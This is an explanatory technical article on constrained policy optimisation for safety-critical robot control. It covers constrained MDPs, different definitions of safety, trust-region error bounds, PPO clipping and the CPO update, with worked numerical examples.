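# Constrained policy optimisation and the limits of trust-region methods for safety-critical control

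## Reinforcement learning under a safety limit

Constrained policy optimisation is a family of methods for training a controller, usually a neural network, to perform a task well while keeping some measure of unsafe behaviour below a set limit. It is a branch of reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to score higher next time. Roboticists use reinforcement learning for tasks such as walking, where writing the control law by hand is hard. Two of their standard training algorithms are trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2015, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. Both improve a controller through many small changes, but neither enforces a safety limit. If a faster gait also damages the robot more often, both algorithms will move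 towards the faster gait unless the score penalises the damage.

Researchers have since added limits to both algorithms in several ways. How much protection a limit gives depends heavily on which of at least four requirements "safe" refers to.

### A hopping robot as a decision problem

In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) trained a simulated one-legged hopper, which is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. At each time step the robot is in a *state*, here 12 numbers that give the positions and velocities of its body and joints. It takes an *action*, a set of torques at the joints, and then receives a *reward* equal to its forward speed, minus a small penalty on effort, plus a bonus of 1 for still being upright. An episode ends when the hopper falls over.

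The controller is a *policy*, written π(a|s), which assigns a probability to each action a in each state s. For a robot with continuous torques, a neural network typically outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the robot draws its torques. The randomness lets the algorithm try slightly different torques and compare the outcomes.

The quantity to maximise is the expected return,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

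where R is the reward, E denotes the average over episodes, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Training also uses two other quantities. The *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards when following the policy. The *advantage* A(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, minus V(s). Suppose the hopper is tipping forward in a state with a value of 80. If a firm push from the foot has an expected return of 86, its advantage is 6. If a weak push usually ends in a fall and has an expected return of 30, its advantage is −50. Training makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely.

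### Adding a cost and a limit

The hopper earns reward for speed, so nothing so far discourages it from running fast enough to break its leg. A designer could subtract a penalty for speeding from the reward, but would have to guess the penalty's weight, because nobody can tell in advance which weight will lead to an acceptable amount of speeding after training. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) say it is notoriously difficult to design rewards that reliably encode which states to avoid, and they favour stating the limit separately.

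The standard way to do so is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought it to neural-network controllers with a method that extends TRPO; their motivating case was a factory robot arm that could harm itself, the plant or people nearby while learning to assemble a product. A CMDP keeps the reward as it is and adds a cost function C. For the hopper, C could be 1 at every step on which the robot exceeds a set speed and 0 otherwise. The *cost return* has the same form as the ordinary return:

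J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ].

The designer chooses a *cost limit* d, and a policy is *feasible* if J_C(π) ≤ d. The problem is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A robot may have several costs, such as one for speed and another for motor temperature, each with its own limit. A feasible policy must stay within all the limits. Value and advantage are defined for costs as they are for rewards. An action has a positive *cost advantage* if it leads to more cost than the policy's average action in the same state.

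Discounting gives later violations less weight. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. Published limits, however, often apply to undiscounted totals. For example, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) sets d = 25 on the total cost of an episode. If a robot commits 25 violations spread evenly over 1,000 steps, its undiscounted cost is 25, but its discounted cost return at γ = 0.99 is only about 2.5. Applying the limit of 25 to the discounted sum would therefore permit about ten times as many violations. The examples below use undiscounted counts.

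### How TRPO and PPO change a policy

Both algorithms collect data by running the current policy, so the data describe the states that this policy visits. A large change in the policy may send the hopper into states that are rare in the data, where the estimated advantages are unreliable. The hopper then falls, its next batch of data consists mostly of falls, and performance can collapse.

TRPO limits the size of each change. It maximises a *surrogate*, an estimate of the new policy's return that uses only data from the old one:

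maximise E[ (π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · A_old(s, a) ] subject to average KL(π_old, π_new) ≤ δ.

The fraction reweights each recorded action by how much more or less likely the new policy would be to take it. The surrogate does not reweight the recorded states, so it ignores that the new policy will visit different ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the *trust region* is the set of policies within a KL divergence of δ from the old one. Schulman and colleagues used δ = 0.01 in all their experiments. For a policy that draws a single torque from a normal distribution of fixed width, this limit allows the mean torque to shift by up to about 0.14 standard deviations per update.

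One TRPO update, in the form that Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, sets out for robotics students, runs as follows:

1. Run the current policy, record states, actions and rewards, and estimate the advantage of each action.
2. Approximate the surrogate by a straight line with slope g, and the KL divergence by a quadratic with a curvature matrix F, both as functions of the change in the network's parameters.
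3. Solve this simplified problem. The best direction is F⁻¹g, which the conjugate gradient method approximates without ever storing F.
4. Shorten the step until the surrogate, recomputed on the recorded data, exceeds its old value and the measured KL divergence is within δ. If no step passes both checks, keep the old policy.
5. Discard the data and collect a new batch.

The derivation starts from a lower bound on the new policy's true return, but the practical algorithm approximates several parts of that bound.

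PPO drops the explicit constraint and builds the caution into the objective. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write r for the probability ratio π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s) and maximise

E[ min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ) ],

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from 1−ε to 1+ε by the nearest end of that interval. A typical ε is 0.2. Take an action with an advantage of 2. Raising its probability by 20% lifts its term in the objective from 2 to 2.4, and any further increase adds nothing, so the incentive stops there. For an action with an advantage of −2 the incentive to make it rarer stops once the ratio has fallen to 0.8. The minimum in the formula covers changes in the wrong direction. If this bad action has become 50% more likely, the objective counts the full loss of −3 and not the clipped −2.4, so the next gradient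 step still pushes the probability back down.

The loop around this objective is short:

1. Run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, usually in many simulated copies at once.
2. Estimate the advantage of each action.
3. Make several passes over the batch, improving the clipped objective by ordinary gradient steps on small random portions of it.
4. Take the result as the new current policy, discard the batch and repeat.

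Clipping removes the incentive for a large policy change but does not prevent one. The network shares its parameters across all states, so updates that suit one action can move the probability of another well outside the clipping interval. Lee therefore warns that clipping is neither a hard trust region nor a safety guarantee. TRPO does not guarantee safety either, because a small KL divergence only means that the new policy resembles the old one, and if the old policy was dangerous, the new one probably is too.

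Engineers adopted these methods largely because the methods require little from them. Neither algorithm needs equations of motion for the robot. Earlier work on learned locomotion mostly relied on hand-designed controllers that already encoded balance and stepping, whereas Schulman and colleagues started from a general-purpose network and a simple reward. The trust region also replaces a hard-to-tune step size with a single number that stayed the same from one robot to the next. PPO then reduced the computation. It requires changing only a few lines of a standard policy-gradient program, and it lets the policy and the value estimate share one network. It is well suited to simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor, where Lee says an on-policy method such as PPO is often the practical default.

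### On-policy and off-policy training

TRPO and PPO are *on-policy* methods, which update the policy using only data from the current policy and then discard that data. *Off-policy* methods, such as the widely used TD3 and SAC, keep past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them many times, including those from much older policies. They need less interaction with the robot, but stale data and repeated updates of the value estimates can introduce errors. Lee suggests using on-policy methods when fresh simulated data are easy to generate and off-policy methods when time on the robot is scarce.

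An on-policy method can estimate the current policy's cost return directly by averaging the costs in its latest batch. Judging a proposed policy from old data is much harder, and Achiam and colleagues used surrogates partly to avoid that problem. Constrained methods with theoretical guarantees have therefore developed mainly from on-policy methods, which Milosevic and colleagues value for supporting rigorous analysis even though they need a lot of data. On a physical robot, however, collecting more data increases the risk of an accident, because the robot must run an unfinished policy for every batch.

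### Four meanings of "safe"

The CMDP defines safety as low expected cost, J_C(π) ≤ d, which limits an average over episodes. If the limit is 25 violations per 1,000-step episode, a policy that commits 25 violations in every episode meets it, and so does a policy that commits none in 39 episodes and 1,000 in the fortieth, because both average 25.

| | Policy A: 25 violations every time | Policy B: 1,000 violations in one episode out of 40 |
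|---|---|---|
| Average violations per episode | 25 | 25 |
| Episodes without any violation | 0% | 97.5% |
| Episodes above 25 violations | 0% | 2.5% |
| Violations in the worst episode | 25 | 1,000 |

Both policies are exactly feasible, and a CMDP gives no basis for preferring either. Which one is worse depends on what a violation physically means. If a violation is a moment of mild overheating, Policy A is tolerable and Policy B burns out a motor about once in 40 runs. If a violation means hitting a person, Policy A hits someone in every run, and Policy B looks better but is still unacceptable.

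A training algorithm that relies on average cost also misses the difference between Policies A and B. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* observes that the common Lagrangian methods, which raise or lower a weight on cost during training, adjust that weight according to J_C(π) − d alone. Both policies would therefore produce the same adjustment. The algorithm must also estimate the average from sampled episodes, which can hide rare violations. A batch of 20 episodes from Policy B contains no violation about 60% of the time, and the policy then appears perfectly safe. *SteinGate* (2026) addresses the averaging problem by applying a function to each episode's total cost before averaging, so that rare, very high-cost episodes weigh more.

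A different requirement limits the *probability of violation*. The robot must complete an episode without any violation with probability at least 1 − α, for some small α. Policy B meets this requirement for α = 0.025, while Policy A fails it for every α below 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to choose a cost function so that any policy meeting an ordinary cumulative limit also meets the probabilistic one. Without discounting, this means the expected number of violations per episode must be at most α. For a 1% chance of violation, the limit is an average of 0.01 violations, which is 2,500 times tighter than 25. A policy can fail this cumulative limit and still meet the probabilistic one. For example, a policy that violates on all 1,000 steps in one episode out of 1,000 has a violation probability of only 0.1%, but it averages 1 violation per episode.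 A designer who uses the cumulative form to obtain probabilistic safety may therefore reject acceptable policies.

A *hard constraint* is stricter still and allows no violation in any state at any time. Control engineers call this a state constraint that must hold at all times. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ranks hard constraints as the strictest, followed by probabilistic constraints and then soft constraints, which only encourage good behaviour. Real controllers mix these levels, often with hard limits on the actuators and softer ones on the state. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) expresses the hard requirement as a zero probability that the cost is ever positive. Because costs cannot be negative, any policy with a cost return of exactly zero meets this requirement. A hard constraint is therefore the special case of the CMDP with d = 0, which policies A and B both fail to satisfy.

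*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes an intermediate version, in which the limit on cumulative cost must hold in every episode with probability 1. With the limit set at 25, Policy A satisfies this constraint and Policy B does not, but Policy A still breaks the speed limit 25 times per run. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a budget over an episode leaves room for individual unsafe actions.

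The remaining distinction is when a requirement applies, which is independent of the other three. Milosevic and colleagues use "safe exploration" for the requirement that every policy during training satisfy the constraints, and "safe convergence" for the requirement that only the final policy do so. A run that breaks its limit in 900 updates and then settles below it achieves safe convergence but not safe exploration. The difference may not matter for a simulated robot, but for a physical one it can mean hundreds of damaging episodes before training produces a safe policy.

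Guarantees about training often hold only with some probability, which readers easily mistake for the probability of an accident. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires J_C(π) ≤ d for every policy it selects for execution, and proves that this holds with high probability over the randomness of learning. Even when it does hold, it bounds only the *expected* cost, so individual episodes can still exceed d, as they do under Policy B.

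### What safety-critical control asks for

A control task is safety-critical if a single failure can injure someone or destroy equipment. Wagner and colleagues argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in such tasks, so a positive cost limit misstates the goal. A robot working among people must not collide with them, and a limit of 25 collisions per episode is no more meaningful than a limit of 5. They add that a positive limit tends to act as a tuning parameter for the algorithm, even though it is presented as part of the problem statement.

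A deployed safety-critical controller therefore needs the hard constraint, or a very small probability of violation where the disturbances have no known bound. Low expected cost is the right requirement for problems such as battery use or wear, where only the total matters. Whether the requirement must also hold during training depends on where training takes place. Wagner and colleagues assume a simulator and leave exploration out of scope. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses constraints that must hold at every step even during learning, as they must for planetary rovers and medical treatment.

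*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard guarantees for cases such as vehicle collisions and aircraft attitude limits, because they require an accurate model of the system and make the controller more cautious. Methods with soft constraints, such as TRPO and PPO with an added cost limit, need no such model. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this is their main advantage, since the algorithm learns about safety from experience. However, it learns most about danger from violating the constraints.

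Testing afterwards can only partly make up for the missing model. To show with 95% confidence that a policy violates its constraint in fewer than one episode in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 independent test episodes without a violation, and no finite number of episodes can establish a probability of zero. The 2025 review recommends using soft constraints to shape behaviour during training and a hard safety filter on the deployed machine to check each action before the robot executes it.

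## What is proved about a single trust-region step

TRPO chooses each new policy using data that the old policy collected, so its surrogate can misjudge the new policy's return. Cost estimates have the same problem, so a new policy that appears feasible in the old data can exceed the cost limit once the robot runs it. Trust-region theory gives an upper bound on this error that holds for any policy and environment, but at the settings engineers use, the bound is usually larger than the greatest cost the robot could incur.

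### An exact formula and its approximation

The argument starts from an exact formula, the *performance-difference identity*, which Schulman and colleagues take from a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford. The advantage A_old(s, a) is the average of R + γV_old(s′) − V_old(s), where s′ is the next state. Suppose the robot runs the new policy, and we add up these terms along its path, discounting each by γᵗ. Every V_old after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The new policy's discounted reward remains, minus V_old at the starting state. Averaging over episodes gives

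J(π_new) − J(π_old) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_old(s, a) ], with s drawn from ρ_new and a from π_new.

Here ρ_new(s) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s) is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends in state s. If γ = 0.99 and the new policy's actions have an average advantage of 0.5 in the states it visits, its return is 50 higher than the old policy's. The identity also holds for costs, with cost advantages in place of reward advantages.

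An algorithm cannot use the identity directly, because ρ_new is unknown until the robot has run the new policy. The surrogate replaces ρ_new with ρ_old, the distribution of states in the batch. Schulman and colleagues point out that the surrogate and the true return have the same value and slope at the old policy. A small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore improves the return too, but the slope alone does not determine how small the step must be.

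A two-step example shows where the error comes from. Suppose the hopper leans forward in 10% of episodes and, once leaning, pushes off hard 10% of the time. Doing both makes it fall, at a cost of 100, so the expected cost is 1. A new policy raises both probabilities to 30%, which raises the expected cost to 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9. The surrogate starts from the old expected cost of 1. It adds 2 for the extra leaning, assuming the old rate of hard pushes, and 2 for the extra hard pushes, assuming the old rate of leaning, for an estimate of 5. If the cost limit is 5, the algorithm would accept the new policy even though its expected cost is 9.

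The missing 4 is the product of the two changes, 0.2 × 0.2 × 100, so halving both would reduce the error from 4 to 1. *Stale but Stable* (2026) derives the exact error for policies that produce finite sequences, which in that paper are text. The error is a sum of similar products, each being the change at one step times the combined change at all later steps.

### Bounding the error

For an arbitrary robot nobody can calculate these products, so the proof limits their size. Achiam and colleagues define

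ε_C = max over s of | E[ A_C,old(s, a) ] |, with a drawn from π_new.

To find ε_C, one would take each state in turn, let the new policy choose one action there and the old policy act from then on, and record how much the expected cost changes. The largest change over all states is ε_C. The bound then takes three steps:

1. The true change in cost and the surrogate differ only in how they weight the states. Their difference is therefore at most ε_C/(1−γ) times the total difference between ρ_new and ρ_old, summed over all states.
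2. That total difference is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average *total variation* between the two policies. In a single state, the total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. It is also the smallest possible chance that the two policies choose different actions when they share the same random numbers. In the worst case, one different action puts the robot on a different path for good, which is why the factor 1/(1−γ) appears again.
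3. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation is at most √(KL/2). Since the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, an average KL divergence of at most δ keeps the average total variation below √(δ/2).

Multiplying the three factors gives a maximum error of √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)².

Earlier versions of the bound measured the policy change differently. Kakade and Langford covered only mixtures, in which the robot follows a new policy with probability α and the old one otherwise, and their error term grows with α². Neural network updates do not produce such mixtures. Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any pair of policies by replacing α with the largest total variation between them in any state. Because a separate constraint for every state is impractical, their algorithm limits the average KL divergence instead, which they called a heuristic.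 *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a bound that uses an average over states, and Achiam and colleagues' version applies it to costs as well as rewards. Schulman's and Achiam's groups write the KL divergence in opposite directions, but *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds either way because total variation is symmetric.

Averaging replaces the squared total variation in the error term with the total variation itself, but ε_C supplies the missing factor. It shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, because the old policy's average advantage is zero in every state. However, ε_C is a maximum over all states, and a limit on the average KL divergence does not control the divergence in any particular state. If a state makes up 1% of the data and the policy stays the same everywhere else, the KL divergence in that state can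 reach 1 while the average is still 0.01. The mean torque there could then shift by 1.4 standard deviations in one update. Rare states, such as the moment before a fall, are often the dangerous ones.

### The worst fall in return and the worst cost

Achiam and colleagues draw two results from the bound. The first concerns any exact trust-region step. Keeping the old policy is always allowed and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the best policy in the trust region has a surrogate gain of at least zero. The return can then fall only by as much as the surrogate is wrong:

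J(π_new) ≥ J(π_old) − √(2δ)·γ·ε_R/(1−γ)²,

where ε_R is the same quantity as ε_C, computed with reward advantages.

The second result applies when the step must also keep the surrogate cost at or below d, as in their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO):

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)².

Falls in return can add up over many updates, because the bound on return is measured from the latest policy each time. The cost bound is always measured from the limit d, so the excess does not accumulate. This bound requires that some policy in the trust region satisfies the surrogate constraint. If the old policy is feasible, it meets this requirement. After an update that overshoots the limit, there may be no such policy, in which case the bound no longer applies.

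Both results also assume exact averages and an exact solution to the optimisation problem, but the working algorithm estimates the averages from a batch and approximates the solution. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) say that CPO's guarantee holds in the limit of infinitely many samples.

A stricter update would remove the excess by adding the error term to the surrogate cost, requiring the sum to stay below d, and subtracting a similar term from the surrogate return. Achiam and colleagues show that this update, starting from a feasible policy, never lowers the return or breaks the limit. They did not use it, because for discount factors close to 1 the error terms are so large that the policy would hardly move. Schulman and colleagues had rejected the penalty in their own theory for the same reason.

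### The bound at ordinary settings

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the excess in the cost bound is

√0.02 × 0.99 × ε_C / 0.01² ≈ 1,400·ε_C.

If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. At ε_C = 0.1 the bound allows an excess of 140, so it rules nothing out.

A small change in the policy can make ε_C equal to 0.1. This happens if, in one state, the new policy's choice of action raises the chance of getting stuck in a dangerous region by one in a thousand, and getting stuck has a cost of 100. With γ = 0.995, the value Achiam and colleagues used to train their robots, the excess is about 5,600·ε_C and the largest possible discounted cost is 200. Their cost limits in the running tasks were 5 and 10.

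The table shows how far δ would have to fall, with γ = 0.99 and ε_C held at 0.1. The last two columns describe a policy that draws one torque from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation.

| δ | Largest excess cost under the bound | Largest shift in mean torque per update | Updates needed to shift it by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 140 | 0.14 standard deviations | about 7 |
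| 0.0002 | 20 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.0000005 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Keeping the excess below 1 requires a δ near 5×10⁻⁷, about 20,000 times smaller than the usual value. Achiam and colleagues collected 50,000 to 100,000 steps for each update in most of their tasks. At that rate, 1,000 updates need 50 to 100 million steps, whereas 7 updates need less than a million. This calculation somewhat overstates the reduction needed in δ, because ε_C would also fall as the updates became smaller. If it fell in proportion to √δ, a δ of about 7×10⁻⁵ would be enough, still 140 times smaller than usual.

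Much of the looseness comes from step 2 of the proof. At δ = 0.01, that step limits the total difference between ρ_new and ρ_old to 14, but two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2. Replacing 14 with 2 gives a tighter bound on the excess, 200·ε_C, or 20 when ε_C is 0.1. This bound gives some information, although a policy with a limit of 2.5 could still reach 22.5. It also holds for a policy change of any size, so the trust region helps only by keeping ε_C small. The original bound, which depends on δ, is tighter only when δ is below about 2×10⁻⁴.

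The bound's pessimistic dependence on the horizon is justified for some systems. A robot walking beside a ledge may never recover from one wrong step, so a small change in its actions can alter everything that follows. A hopper that regains its balance within ten steps is much less vulnerable to such a change, but the bound treats the two robots alike because it contains no information about recovery.

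The bound has a different power of (1−γ) in some papers. Milosevic and colleagues, for example, multiply returns and costs by (1−γ), which turns a discounted total into a weighted average per step. If the advantages stay unscaled, the excess becomes √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1−γ), or 14·ε_C at the settings above. The scaling also reduces the largest possible cost from 100 to 1, so an ε_C of 0.1 still gives an excess of 1.4 times the maximum. If a paper also scales the advantages, the denominator is (1−γ)² again. A reader comparing two bounds therefore needs to check how each paper defines its returns, advantages and cost limit.

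### Attempts to tighten the bound

Recent work has changed the form of the bound more than its size. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives an undiscounted version for episodes of fixed length T. The error constant grows with the square of the horizon, which is T in this version and 1/(1−γ) in the discounted one. By the paper's formulas, the constant for an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps is about 29 times as large as the one for γ = 0.99, while the largest possible cost is only 10 times as large. The common benchmark limit of 25 violations per 1,000 steps is also undiscounted. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from the form with the largest total variation squared, whose coefficient also contains 1/(1−γ)².

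*Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026), which applies CPO to a trading system, obtains an error bound proportional to δ instead of √δ. With δ = 0.01, this reduces the factor from 0.1 to 0.01. The proof treats the cost return as a smooth function of the network's parameters and bounds the error of its linear approximation by (L/μ)·δ. L is the largest curvature of the cost return, and μ is the smallest curvature of the KL divergence in any direction. The bound therefore requires every change of parameters to change the policy by at least a minimum amount.

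In a neural network, some parameter changes leave the output almost unchanged, which pushes μ towards zero and the bound towards infinity. A long horizon still loosens the bound, because it normally increases L. A designer who could measure L and μ for a particular robot would have a more useful bound than the one from Achiam and colleagues, but estimating the largest curvature over a whole region of parameters is hard.

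In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) similarly consider the local bounds of trust-region methods useful when the region is small, but conclude that these methods as a group do not formally guarantee a safe update, even late in training.

### Why clipping does not enforce a trust region

The bound requires a limit on the KL divergence or the total variation. TRPO measures the KL divergence and shortens any step whose divergence exceeds δ. PPO's clipped objective contains no such limit, and its probability ratios can move outside the clipping interval.

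The first concerns actions in the batch. The network shares its parameters across states, so updates for other actions can raise a good action's ratio above 1.2. That action's own term in the objective is then flat, so it contributes no gradient to lower the ratio, even if the ratio reaches 3.

The second concerns actions missing from the batch, which have no ratio to clip. Suppose that in some state the old policy chooses a cautious action with probability 0.999 and a reckless one with probability 0.001. The batch contains a single visit to this state, in which the robot acted cautiously and a noisy estimate gave that action a negative advantage. PPO's objective improves as this action's probability falls, until the ratio reaches 0.8. The cautious action then has probability 0.799 and the reckless one 0.201, about 200 times its old value. The only recorded ratio is still within the allowed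 interval, at its edge, but the KL divergence in this state is about 0.22, or 22 times TRPO's usual limit. A robot with continuous states seldom visits exactly the same state twice, so one sample per state is normal.

A hard limit on the ratio of every action in every state would be a trust region. With PPO's usual clipping range of 0.2, it would keep the total variation below 0.1. The excess in the cost bound would then be about 2,000·ε_C, worse than the 1,400·ε_C for TRPO. That range would therefore be too wide for a useful guarantee even if PPO enforced it.

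Many PPO programs also measure the KL divergence during training and stop reusing a batch when the divergence grows too large. This helps, but the measurement covers only the sampled states. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, warn that such a check does not bound the true average divergence without further calibration.

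### What recent proofs guarantee for PPO

Several 2026 proofs give PPO a different kind of guarantee. Most concern *stationarity*, meaning that the gradient of the return becomes small at some point in training, so further small changes to the policy would barely help.

Su and colleagues cover the most complete version of PPO, with a learned value estimate, clipping and repeated use of each batch. They assume that the average KL divergence stays within a budget after every gradient step, rather than deriving this from clipping. They also assume a minimum probability for every relevant action, because a limit on the average KL divergence does not bound individual probability ratios. Under these and several smoothness assumptions, the average squared gradient and the error in the value estimate both shrink in proportion to T^(−2/5), where T is the number of gradient steps, provided that the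 batches grow and the KL budget shrinks along the way.

Contrary to a common intuition about tuning, a narrower clipping range weakens their guarantee. For a fixed KL budget, the error term due to clipping grows roughly as one over the square of the clipping range. This term is part of an upper bound, and the real error may behave differently. Their experiments use chains of two and eight steps to illustrate the mechanisms and do not test the predicted rate. They state that the theory does not cover unrestricted neural-network PPO.

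Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, abandon the connection to TRPO, which they call "rather heuristic". They treat PPO as ordinary gradient ascent with extra steps that reuse old data. The gradient error in these steps is at most a constant times the distance the parameters have moved since the robot collected the batch. If the learning rate is small enough, the errors stay small enough that training comes close to a stationary point. The remaining gap depends on the batch size and on the bias of the estimated advantages.

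The proof requires a finite set of states and actions, and a limit on how fast the log-probability of any action can change with the parameters. The normal distributions in most robot policies break that limit, because the rate of change grows without bound for torques far from the mean. The proof also simplifies the clipping by dropping every sample whose ratio is outside the interval, whatever its advantage. In real PPO, such a sample still contributes if the ratio has moved in the harmful direction. Döring and colleagues call their constants "huge" and offer them to help readers understand the algorithm's structure. They do not claim that engineers can use the constants directly.

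Two further proofs apply to narrower settings. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) allows normal distributions of fixed width. It applies PPO's objective to a planner that samples possible action sequences, and shows that the smallest squared gradient over K updates falls in proportion to 1/K. The result assumes exact averages, as if every batch were infinitely large. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves global convergence, a stronger property, for a simplified algorithm called PPO-Lite, assuming finitely many candidate policies. For one standard type of policy, the proof adds an explicit KL penalty and requires the clipping interval to be wide enough.

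These theorems all concern the task objective, and a policy that earns its reward by breaking the speed limit can be stationary, or even optimal, for that objective. Unlike Achiam and colleagues' result for an exact constrained step, the theorems do not bound the cost return after a single update.

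## How Constrained Policy Optimization turns the proof into an algorithm

The exact CPO update selects the policy with the highest surrogate return among those in the trust region whose surrogate cost is at most d. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network, because the two surrogates and the KL divergence are complicated functions of thousands of parameters. So Achiam and colleagues approximate all three with simple functions, solve the simpler problem by formula, and check the answer against the recorded data. The worst-case bounds apply only to the exact update.

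### The approximate problem

Write x for the change in the network's parameters. CPO estimates four quantities from the latest batch:

- g, the gradient of the surrogate return
- b, the gradient of the surrogate cost
- H, the curvature matrix of the KL divergence (the matrix F in the TRPO steps above)
- c = J_C(π_old) − d, the amount by which the current policy exceeds its cost limit, which is negative when there is slack

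The approximate problem is then to

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Constrained Policy Optimization uses TRPO's approximations and adds a second linear one, for the cost. The KL divergence needs a quadratic approximation because its value and slope are both zero at the old policy.

Suppose a policy has only two parameters. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, which allows any step of length up to 1. (This δ is 50 times the usual value, chosen to give round numbers.) Let g = (1, 0), so the return depends only on the first parameter, and b = (1, 1), so raising either parameter raises the cost.

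TRPO ignores the cost and steps to (1, 0). If the cost starts 0.2 below the limit, this step raises it by 1 and overshoots the limit by 0.8. Shortening the step to (0.2, 0) would respect the limit but raise the return by only 0.2. CPO instead turns the step to (0.8, −0.6), which keeps its length at 1 and raises the return by 0.8. The cost rises by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which exactly reaches the limit.

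### Solving for the step

Searching over thousands of parameters for the best x would be slow. CPO solves the *dual problem* instead, which has only one unknown per constraint: a multiplier λ for the trust region and a Lagrange multiplier ν for the cost limit. These two numbers determine the step:

x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νb).

This update is a TRPO step for a combined objective, the return minus ν times the cost. In the example, ν is about 0.43 and 1/λ is 1.4. The combined gradient is (0.57, −0.43), and multiplying it by 1.4 gives (0.8, −0.6). The multiplier ν is also the rate at which the step's gain in return grows as the limit is raised, so raising the limit by 0.01 would increase that gain by about 0.0043.

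For a single limit, Achiam and colleagues derive λ and ν in closed form. Let q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. When both constraints restrict the step,

λ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s) ) and ν = (λc + r)/s.

(Their appendix omits the factor ½ from the trust region and minimises instead of maximising, so it has δ in place of 2δ and the opposite sign for r.)

The quantity c²/s also determines whether one update can reach the cost limit. It is the smallest value of xᵀHx among steps x that end exactly on the limit, so if it exceeds 2δ, no step in the trust region reaches the limit. A policy below the limit can then take the ordinary TRPO step, since every step in the trust region is safe, but a policy above the limit cannot get back to it in one update. In the example, s = 2, so the limit is out of reach when the cost is more than 1.41 from it on either side.

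When no step in the trust region suffices, CPO makes a *recovery update*, which ignores the return and lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b.

The table gives CPO's step in the two-parameter example for five starting costs.

| Cost before the update | ν | Step | Change in return | Predicted cost after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 below the limit | 0 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0.5 below |
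| 0.2 below | 0.43 | (0.8, −0.6) | +0.8 | at the limit |
| 0.2 above | 0.57 | (0.6, −0.8) | +0.6 | at the limit |
| 1.4 above | 4 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | at the limit |
| 1.5 above | none (recovery) | (−0.71, −0.71) | −0.71 | 0.09 above |

CPO can sometimes correct an infeasible policy without a recovery update. When the cost is 0.2 above the limit, CPO removes the excess and still increases return. As the excess approaches 1.41, ν grows without bound and the step turns towards −H⁻¹b, the direction of the recovery update. Achiam and colleagues use this limiting case to justify the recovery formula.

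The recovery update in the last row lowers the return by 0.71. If the gradients stay the same, the next update steps to (0.66, −0.75), which brings the cost to the limit and regains most of the lost return. In practice, the gradients change between updates, and a policy far above its cost limit may need many recovery updates in a row.

Achiam and colleagues define this update only for a single cost, and their experiments use only one. With several limits, the dual problem has one multiplier for each, but a robot that exceeds two limits at once would need a rule for which cost to lower first.

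### One complete update

For a neural network, CPO combines these formulas with the machinery of TRPO:

1. Run the current policy and record states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate reward and cost advantages with two learned value functions, and average over the batch to obtain g, b and c.
3. Compute H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b by the conjugate gradient method.
4. Compare c²/s with 2δ. Calculate λ, ν and the step, or the recovery update if no step suffices.
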